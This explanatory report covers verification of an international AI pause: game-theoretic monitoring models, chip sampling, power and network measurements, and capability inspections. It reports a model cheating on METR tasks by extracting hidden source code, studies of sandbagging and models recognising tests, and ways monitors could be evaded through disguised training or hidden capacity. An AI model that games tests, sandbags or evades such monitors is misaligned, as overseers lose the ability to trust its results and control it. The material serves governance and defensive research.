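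Even after both countries have accepted monitoring, a race remains an equilibrium, so each country's doubts about its rival still matter. With the minimum monitoring at the start of the pause, cheating on a compliant rival is worth exactly as much as complying, so any suspicion that the rival is cheating makes a country prefer to advance. Raising the intensity from 0.032 to 0.045 findings a month would cost each country 1.2 instead of 0.86, and compliance would then be the better choice for a country at least 52 percent confident that its rival is complying. By month 18 there is almost no money left for monitoring above the minimum. Even if the countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, the follower would need to be about 92 percent confident that the leader is complying. The leader would need only about 42 percent confidence in the follower, because monitors would still have 12 months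 to discover a breakout by the leader.

The agreement is therefore most fragile in its last months, starting well before the formal end date. Gan claims only that a cooperative equilibrium exists up to month 18.9, and notes that nothing in the model ensures countries will reach it.

### The assumptions behind month 18.9

Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values assigned to survival and control. If sole control were worth 5 instead of 4, the agreement would end at about month 14. At 3, it would last until about month 30. At 2, a successful breakout and a joint pause would both be worth 1.6, so nobody would gain by cheating and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. In this model, the disagreement over whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma therefore becomes a disagreement over the value of sole control, which nobody can observe.

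The risks in the game are also much milder than those in the simulations of the same scenario, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart and race, so at first its threat to restart is not credible and monitoring can't deter a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement holds until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk of full-speed development from 75 to 25 percent, the threat is credible from the start but cooperation is worth less, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. In both versions the agreement falls well short of 18.9 months, so that figure depends on governments perceiving the danger differently from the simulation.

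The baseline fixes the leader's response window at 12 months, although growing computing power would also speed up a secret programme run by the leader. If the leader instead needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to win, its window shrinks faster than the follower's, which brings the end forward to month 12.4.

The follower's gain from breaking out is also unclear. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but then slows down because it no longer benefits from diffusion. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, even an undetected breakout fails. Gan's payoffs therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower can use it for military advantage.

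Monitors in the model never raise a false alarm. If two compliant countries instead faced a 10 percent risk of a false alarm that restarts the race, with the other payoffs unchanged, C would fall to 2.35, the critical window would lengthen to 9.8 months and the agreement would end at about month 8. More intensive monitoring would probably produce more false alarms, which would shorten the agreement further. The model's cost of monitoring includes money and staff but not the military secrets that inspections may reveal, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

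Some of the simplifications work against cooperation. Each review stands alone, so a country can't lose future benefits by cheating now. It could if the agreement came up for renewal many times. On the other hand, a country that has broken out can't change its mind, and the two countries can't renegotiate.

The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of it. The two bounds are simple enough to confirm by hand. The catch-up times depend on the code, but when Gan repeats the main calculation with development taking 36 months instead of 18, he gets almost the same end date, month 19.1.

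### Whether computing power has to grow

The clock depends on growth in computing power. An agreement could restrict that growth, but Plan A would let it continue. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that more computing power lets developers choose safer, less efficient methods without giving up capability. Chips are also easier to guard than algorithms, which would leak to secret projects.

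Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, objects that the accumulated chips would make the pause unstable, because one project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week and anyone who feared this would be tempted to go first. By the paper's figures, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, it would run 25 times as fast if the pause broke down in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040.

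This is Gan's argument in a more extreme form, though the second 100-fold increase amounts to about one doubling a year, half the rate in his baseline. Under his formula, slower growth makes the agreement last considerably longer. If the rivals are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive, the agreement ends at about month 22 when computing power doubles every 12 months, compared with month 12.4 when it doubles every six. A follow-up to *Plan A* lists international limits on the stock or flow of chips as an alternative for further study.

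Growth in a country's computing power matters for a secret breakout only if the cheat can use the new chips. Gan assumes that it can, by having the follower's secret programme grow with the country's total computing power. Under Plan A, new chips would go to audited data centres, so a secret project would have to rely mainly on chips that its government had hidden. Plan A estimates that a well-run Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power.

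In Gan's equations, the time a secret project needs to catch up depends on whether its stock of chips grows. One example is a project that is six months behind, gets no help from diffusion and starts with 1 percent of the leader's research computing power. If its chips multiply as fast as the leader's, it needs about 24 months to catch up when it starts on the first day of the pause, and fewer than 10 when it starts two years later. If its stock of chips never grows, it needs about 51 months whenever it starts. Diffusion would shorten all of these times. Plan A would encourage diffusion by making research public, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that full transparency would leak 38 percent of capability progress to secret projects, compared with 7 percent under the strictest secrecy.

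Audited chips could still be used in an open breakout, in which a government expels the inspectors and seizes its own data centres. The other side would detect this immediately but have little time to respond. To reduce this danger, Plan A proposes building new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its sites against the other, so each would destroy its own chips on leaving, and both would fall back on smaller agreed reserves. This would limit the speed of a renewed race, provided that both countries agreed to put their most valuable machines within a rival's reach and did destroy the chips.

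The price of monitoring may matter even more than the growth of computing power. In the baseline, monitoring uses 57 percent of the gain from cooperation on the first day. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, put the initial verification hardware at a few billion dollars and the added cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 percent. If that bought reliable detection, the countries could afford far more monitoring than in Gan's example, and the agreement could outlast a 36-month pause. But Gan's unit cost of 27 has no equivalent in dollars, and nobody has established how many findings per month the proposed hardware would deliver.

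## Verifying computing power and training runs

Gan's model includes the number of findings monitors make in a month, but not what they examine. Most proposals would have them examine compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Shavit (2023) gives the usual reasons in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Training the most advanced models takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make such chips. However, a training run for a medical model and one for a cyberweapon can use identical hardware and differ only in their code and data. Monitors therefore have to establish both where the chips are and what developers used them for.

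### A claim that inspectors can check

Inspectors can only check claims narrow enough for evidence to prove them false, and a promise to develop AI cautiously is too broad. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo gives three examples of checkable claims: that a set of chips runs finished models but trains none, that the model running on them has passed certain tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 2026) also examines how to turn policy goals into checkable claims, and discusses three complementary ways of checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

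Researchers have often studied how to verify a country's claim that it has done no training run above a stated size, measured in arithmetic operations. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order temporarily required developers to report their models. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day, so a run of that size takes about 1.16 million chip-days. A data centre with 20,000 H100s could finish it in 58 days at full speed. Real runs are slower, but an inspector should plan for the fastest possible run.

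*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and co-authors, divides the inspector's task into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other work, and that no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips are large enough for a violation.

The process starts with a declaration in which the developer lists its chips and the work they did. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could use the declaration for "compute accounting," confirming as much of the work as they can and then checking whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation.

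Suppose the data centre with 20,000 chips has 1.8 million chip-days available over 90 days, and inspectors confirm how it used 1.5 million of them. The remaining 300,000 would allow about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, just over a quarter of the limit, so the site passes. But four such sites together have enough unexplained time for a run just above the limit. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained time across the whole country.

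### Counting and sampling the declared chips

Counting chips needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The inspectors would learn where the chips are and see inside the buildings. Chips could instead report their location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. This might reveal only their general area, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include on-site inspectors, and four include on-chip checks.

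Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose a country declares one million chips and secretly uses 1 percent of them, or 10,000, for a forbidden run. At full speed, the run reaches 10^26 operations in 116 days. Each chip that an inspector picks at random has a 99 percent chance of being innocent, so the chance of finding at least one misused chip in k checks is

1 − 0.99^k.

The chance of finding the violation first reaches 95 percent at k = 299 checks. The required number of checks would be practically the same for 100,000 chips or ten million, because it depends on the share of chips that the country misuses, not on the total. Inspectors who made 100 checks a month would reach that 95 percent chance by about day 90, nearly four weeks before the run ended.

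The calculation assumes that checking a misused chip always exposes the misuse. If it did so only half the time, inspectors would need 598 checks. They also have to choose the chips at random, as inspection games show.

Large runs are easier to catch than small ones because they occupy more chips. Shavit estimated that a worldwide system with ten million chips would need about 2.4 million checks a year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within 30 days. For a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, it would need about 6,000. Shavit also estimated that catching runs of 10^25 operations on faster chips would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

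### Reconstructing a training run

Inspectors cannot tell what a chip has been used for by looking at it, so they need a record of its work. Shavit's 2023 proposal was an early design for such a record. At random moments, software built into the chip would store a digital fingerprint of whichever of the model's weights were in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. For each fingerprint inspectors found, the developer would have to produce the transcript of a run that resulted in those weights.

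To test the transcript, both sides would use a small, neutral group of computers that neither could secretly control. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so they would repeat only a few short segments and compare the results. The results would never match exactly, because tiny hardware variations accumulate during training. The inspectors would see fingerprints and the test result, but not the data or the weights.

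The main danger is a forged transcript. Shavit assumes that a government might spend more on the forgery than on the forbidden run. Researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier method for proving who had trained a model, and Shavit left designing a secure one as an open problem. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated proof of training as requiring research and development. It also found no prototype of a system that requires several governments to approve a large run cryptographically before it can start. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a working system that produces signed, fingerprinted records of training, but it handles only tables and images, in tasks far smaller than frontier training.

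Detection might also come too late for a rival to respond. Shavit's calculation concerns catching a run within a set number of days after it finishes, and its guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit. Shavit proposes setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the limit and sampling chips continuously, which would require more checks.

### Network and power measurements

Other proposals put the measuring equipment outside the chips, where inspectors can guard it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would sit on every data line into and out of a data centre. It would fingerprint all the traffic, and inspectors could later ask the operator to reproduce, in a secure facility, the work behind any fingerprint. If the operator had misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random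 checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing this. The inspectors would receive only fingerprints, and the operator could monitor the line to the inspectors to make sure it carried nothing else.

The device is meant to prevent the results of a forbidden run from leaving the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the run itself. It works only if guards make sure that nobody adds a hidden cable or carries out a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have not built it. They estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but the cost of equipping a country is hard to infer from that estimate.

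Electric power has received the most testing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They then disguised the training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent, and tested the software on each disguise after giving it examples of the others. It still detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate was 48 to 88 percent, which an additional rule raised to 98 to 100 percent.

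That method needs examples of cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that learns only what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, although the chip was idle for most of that time. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands at once, but they would then miss violations on a few chips.

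An alarm in Kimpson's test means only that the work was not on the list, so inspectors would still have to investigate. A more serious problem is that inspectors record the permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept hidden training and raise no alarm. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor by running their own training. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip, and the disguises were not designed to defeat this particular monitor. The result is therefore better evidence that the method can work than that it would withstand a determined government.

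### How much work a power meter can miss

Inspectors might also estimate how much computing took place from the electricity used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that this is difficult because the energy an operation takes depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can do its declared work with less energy than the inspector assumes and use the difference for hidden work.

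Let u be the share of capacity that the declared work uses, e₁ and e₂ the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation, and e₃ the lowest energy per hidden operation. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the energy readings allow hidden work of up to

u(e₂ − e₁)/e₃

as a share of the site's capacity. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the chips have free. If u is 0.5, e₁ is 1.0, e₂ is 1.4 and e₃ is 0.8, up to 25 percent of capacity could go unnoticed. If inspectors reran the declared work and narrowed its energy to between 1.20 and 1.25, the figure would fall to about 3 percent.

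Kimpson and colleagues took measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to estimate how much work an operator could hide. With no other information, the upper bound on hidden work was 116 percent of declared capacity. The bound can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. A deceptive schedule that drew the same total energy could hide at least 41 percent. Reruns and the tightest restrictions on the operator lowered the upper bound to 5.9 percent.

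If these figures applied to the 20,000-chip data centre, 41 percent of its capacity over 90 days would allow 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so two such sites could together exceed the limit. At 5.9 percent, exceeding it would take 11 sites. Power readings are therefore useful mainly when combined with reruns, which require a neutral facility that does not yet exist.

A slower meter on the whole building might be enough to detect training, if not to measure it. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a detector that tracks this rhythm caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the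 detector still caught at least 87 percent of these runs over a full day. In small experiments, that disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. If this held for the 10,000 misused chips, their run would take between 223 and 425 days instead of 116, giving inspectors much more time. But the power data came from a simulation, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger the detector.

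Power measurements also reveal more than whether a developer is complying. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models and the text that users had typed. A fast probe on every chip could therefore be used for espionage, the danger that Coe and Vaynman's model describes. A building-level meter gives much coarser readings but can't show which chip did what.

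### Chips that nobody declared

The 299 checks and the 95 percent figure apply only to declared chips. If the country puts its 10,000 chips in a secret building instead of a declared data centre, inspectors could examine all one million declared chips and find nothing wrong. Power meters and network devices have the same limitation, because someone has to know where to install them.

Supply-chain records provide an independent chip count to compare with a country's declaration. In Shavit's proposal, an international body would monitor chip factories, trace each chip to its owner and keep a directory of chip owners. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Suppose the records show that a country received 1,020,000 chips, but it declares one million and can prove that another 8,000 were destroyed or exported. The 12,000 chips unaccounted for could finish a training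 run of 10^26 operations in 96 days.

This works only if the records are very accurate. An error of 1 percent would be about 10,000 chips, almost as many as are missing, so the shortfall might have an innocent explanation. Inspectors of plutonium plants face the same difficulty. Chips already in use are the hardest to trace, and Shavit noted that owners had bought hundreds of thousands before anyone proposed such a directory. Plan A estimates that a well-run Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. If the world had ten million H100s, that would be 50,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 23 days.

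Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and improved methods let many small sites train a model together. Intelligence agencies would still have to look for secret sites, since records can show that chips are missing but not where they went. Satellite images, intercepted messages and informants might reveal them. But an agency may be unwilling to explain how it found a site, which makes its evidence hard to use before an international body.

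### Six layers and three approaches

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines these methods into six largely independent layers. Three are technical and three depend on people.

| Layer | What it could detect | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Logs or fingerprints for confidential analysis | Simple versions are common; versions that resist a state need research and perhaps new chips |
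| Network taps | Data that doesn't fit the declared work | Fingerprints, with the contents kept in a secure facility | Designs exist; some types would fit existing chips |
| Power and other physical sensors | Hidden training or unexplained work | Power readings, which can expose technical secrets | Tests on single chips and in simulation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff disclose within the agreed scope | Available now, but effectiveness is unclear |
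| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of a project | Staff knowledge of the project | Available soon, but skilled liars may pass |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, smuggling and hidden runs | Potentially far more than compliance | Already in use, but hard for others to confirm |

Extra layers are useful because a violator has to get past all of them. Suppose that, for a secret data centre, chip records have a 50 percent chance of raising the alarm, intelligence agencies 40 percent and whistleblowers 30 percent. If these chances are independent, all three fail with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 percent, so the overall detection probability is 79 percent. That is well above the 32 percent Gan's baseline requires, provided the alarm comes in time. But the chances may not be independent, because a small military project with loyal staff might escape both whistleblowers and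 foreign agents.

Shih and colleagues' three approaches cut across these layers. Judging by the names, oversight-based verification relies on people with access to sites, records and staff. It can uncover many kinds of violation and is the quickest to start, but inspectors may see much that is unrelated to the agreement. Proof-based verification would include Shavit's transcripts and other cryptographic evidence. It could show that a declared run followed the rules while revealing almost nothing else, but it is the least mature for large models. Infrastructure-based verification would rely on equipment in and around the data centre, such as network taps and power sensors. It could reveal undeclared work on known chips, but its prototypes are at an early stage. Shih and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, as well as talks with governments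 and industry.

Researchers estimate that the technical methods would take years to develop. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips, but they consider the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed unready. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Both estimates depend on political support that did not exist at the time.

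Amodo is building a pilot that recomputes declared work on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's account of the two projects gives no results from either. It also reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing the automation of AI development.

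### When computing power is a poor guide

Capabilities would still rise under a perfectly verified compute limit if algorithms kept improving. If the computing needed for a given capability halved each year, a run of 1.25 × 10^25 operations would achieve after three years what had taken 10^26. The run would need only 1,250 chips over the same 116 days, instead of 10,000. Inspectors sampling the million declared chips would need 2,396 checks instead of 299. A secret site with 1,250 chips would also be far below the 10,000 H100-equivalents that *How to Catch a GPU* uses for a facility that outsiders can detect.

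Lowering the limit to keep pace would cover more ordinary projects and require more inspections. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Research is harder to monitor than chips, so verifying compliance with the research restrictions would depend more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

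Inspectors need to consider small sites because a training run can be distributed across them. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, and they expect a government that wanted to break a ban to use this method. One countermeasure is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could have fast internal links but an external link that is fast enough to send a chatbot's answers and too slow for efficient joint training. Inspectors would not have to see any code, and engineers could probably build the system with minor changes to existing technology. Training methods that need less communication would make the limit less effective.

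A rule about training also leaves developers free to use their chips to run finished models (inference). Many copies of a capable model could work on designing its successor without any training run above the limit. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover inference and the further training of existing models, which would require inspectors to know where every copy of a model was running. One approach they consider promising is to keep the weights inside a secure data centre and monitor it closely.

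Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training a model from running it. The model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts its weights, so much of the computing goes into running the model to produce the attempts. An agreement that limits training would have to state whether those attempts count. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, and a developer spends 9 × 10^25 on attempts and 2 × 10^25 on adjustments. The run exceeds the limit if both count, but is well below it if only the adjustments do.

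Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to verify afterwards. One of Shavit's defences against forgery is to have developers commit to their training data before a run begins, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of that data during the run. The power tests on H200 chips provide only indirect evidence, since neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included reinforcement learning. The closest case is Kimpson's hidden episodes, in which training alternated with inference. The monitor flagged them because the operator had declared no training. If the operator had declared a small reinforcement learning project, an alarm would not have shown whether the project was larger than agreed.

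## Verifying what a rival's system can do

Because better algorithms weaken a limit on compute, an agreement could instead limit what AI systems can do. For example, it could ban any system that can carry out AI research without human help, and inspectors could test for that ability. But such a limit is harder to verify than a limit on compute, because a test shows only what a system did under particular conditions. Completing a task shows that a system can do it, but a system that fails may still have the ability. It may have been given the wrong instructions, tools or settings, or it may have failed on purpose.

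A developer that keeps to the limit has to show that its system can't do something, so its evidence consists of failures. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a system has a forbidden ability, and that its test would bring the ability out 60 percent of the time. If the system fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5),

or about 29 percent. With a test that brings out the ability 95 percent of the time, it would fall to about 5 percent. Repeating the weaker test adds little if the system fails for the same reason each time.

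### Tests with the developer's help

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. A model plays them through a harness, software that connects it to the test and controls what information it retains between moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard one kept only the notes the model wrote. The other, the "provider adapter", also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores.

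| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If an agreement had banned systems scoring above 70 percent, Astra would, at every level of effort, have passed an inspection that used the standard harness and failed one that used the adapter. ARC Prize considers both results informative, because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions and the adapter shows what a model does with features its developer designed for it. A capability limit has to be based on the higher score, since a violator would use whichever harness worked best.

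OpenAI had already found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company investigated Sol's low score because the model had solved a longstanding mathematical problem and finished complex video games. Two settings, which preserved the model's reasoning and condensed its history, raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI knew it had trained the model to work with these settings, but a rival's inspectors might not, and a developer trying to hide its model's abilities would not tell them.

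Cheating by the model causes a different problem. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its raw reasoning through an online interface. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

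If METR counts cheating as failure, it estimates Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. If it counts cheating as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If a treaty set a limit of 40 hours, whether Sol complied would depend on the scoring rule. Neither counting cheating as failure nor counting it as success suits an inspector, because a model that finds the answer in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can do the task, but might have managed it honestly. The model's skill at getting around restrictions may also worry a rival.

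### Hidden ability

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a capability test. A developer can train a system to sandbag, or a system might do so on its own, for instance because it expects a high score to bring restrictions. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because testers have to compare a system's performance with its true ability, which they may not know.

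*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on detection. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability during tests. The other three did not, but some had misleading quirks. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models. They had the models' weights and could read and change every instruction, which is much more access than METR had to Sol.

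The testers first spent up to 160 hours examining five models, two of which were sandbagging, without retraining them. They classified one model correctly. They identified one sandbagger but judged the other honest, and they mistook all three honest models for sandbaggers. They were "confident that the only model that should be deployed" was the sandbagger they had missed. With up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly. They identified the sandbagger they had missed but judged the other one honest, and they still mistook two honest models for sandbaggers.

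Five models are too few to estimate detection rates, but they show how much false accusations could matter. In the basic pausing game, catching half the sandbaggers would be just enough to deter cheating. If an honest developer also faced a two-in-three chance of a false accusation that restarted the race, the expected payoff from complying would fall from 3 to 2.33, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating would rise from 50 to 83 percent.

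Reading the models' answers and trying different instructions mostly misled the testers. They also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the quirks also set them off, and the testers didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability*, a paper from November 2026, cites later work by Natarajan and colleagues, who found that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

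Retraining worked best. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct solution to a test restored its full performance on that test, although for one of the two models the researchers confirmed this only after the contest. The training raised that model's accuracy by 35 percentage points, although only 13 had been hidden, and raised an honest model's accuracy on another test by 10 points. Retraining therefore doesn't reliably distinguish hidden ability from ordinary room for improvement.

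Inspectors enforcing a capability limit may not need to know whether a system that tests below the limit is underperforming deliberately. A rival has reason to worry even about an honest system if it exceeds the limit after seeing a single example, because its developer could easily provide one. The agreement would then have to define capability to include whatever a system can do after a stated amount of retraining.

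However, inspectors would need a correct example of the forbidden task. Examples of other tasks did not help unlock the model that hid only one kind of skill, and open-ended work such as research may have no correct answer to train on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a system could perform well during retraining and continue to sandbag elsewhere. Their models had learned to underperform directly, which resembles what a dishonest developer might do. A system that reasons about whether to sandbag might be easier or harder to expose. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that publishing its account of sandbagging could help both auditors and people who want to defeat them.

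### Systems that recognise tests

A system that sandbags on its own has to know when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using only the access that any customer can buy. They asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Scores ranged from 76 percent, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 89 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

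These figures don't show whether a model would notice a test without being asked, or whether it would then act differently. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what a model notices spontaneously, but only if the model answers honestly. A system that sandbags would also have an incentive to hide its ability to recognise tests.

The evidence on whether models behave differently in tests is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they remark that they are in a test. Hua and colleagues, by contrast, trained a model to behave differently in tests. They could make it behave in a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity, but this requires access to the model's internals.

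A dishonest developer knows when the inspectors are coming, so it can change the system's settings or give them a weaker model even if the system itself can't recognise tests.

### What a rival's inspectors would need

An inspection that allowed for these tricks would have five requirements. Parts of each exist, mostly between organisations that already cooperate.

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
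|---|---|---|
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Prototypes that tie a test result to a particular set of weights | Hardware that both rivals trust |
| Enough access to bring out the model's best performance | Voluntary access for outside testers | A right to retrain the model and learn its best settings |
| Agreed tasks | Many benchmarks | Agreement on which scores indicate danger |
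| Secrecy for both sides | Pilots that hide the weights from testers and the questions from developers | A version that rival states would accept |
| Retesting after changes | Fingerprints that reveal altered weights | Reliable records of new settings and tools, and a right to return |

Proof of a model's identity relies on a secure enclave, a shielded part of a processor that encrypts the data it is using and signs a record of what it ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which the developer loads its encrypted weights into the enclave and the auditor loads its encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links fingerprints of the weights and the test to the result. When the developer later deploys the model, another enclave checks that the weights match the record before it answers users, and each answer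 comes with a signed proof.

The prototype ran on ordinary processors and was about 100 times slower than a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with enclaves could cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a related system that saves time by fingerprinting the weights once and signing records in batches.

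Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress a small model. The compressed version answered 51 percent of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 59 percent for the uncompressed version on a graphics chip. A developer that has to prove its model meets a minimum standard might accept this loss, but if the rule sets a capability ceiling, testing the compressed model would make the real one look safer than it is.

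A different harness raised Astra's score with no retraining, so checking that the weights match is not enough to verify what a system can do. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that enclaves also certify the settings and software around a model and record every change in a log that reveals tampering. Inspectors could use the log to decide when to retest, but they would also have to return at regular intervals because staff and customers could build better harnesses outside the enclave. Test runs need not be expensive, since ARC Prize spent between about $17,000 and $50,000 on each of its Astra runs.

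Both sides must also trust the enclave's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights or the test questions.

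In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a "double-blind" pilot in which outside testers couldn't see the weights of its Gemini model and Google couldn't see their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the pilot as the first of its kind. OpenMined's earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used a public model as a stand-in. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) had pointed out that existing methods protected testers' secrets particularly badly, a gap that Google's pilot addresses. But the pilot ran on Google's own cloud, where a rival government would hesitate to put secret questions about weapons or cyberattacks.

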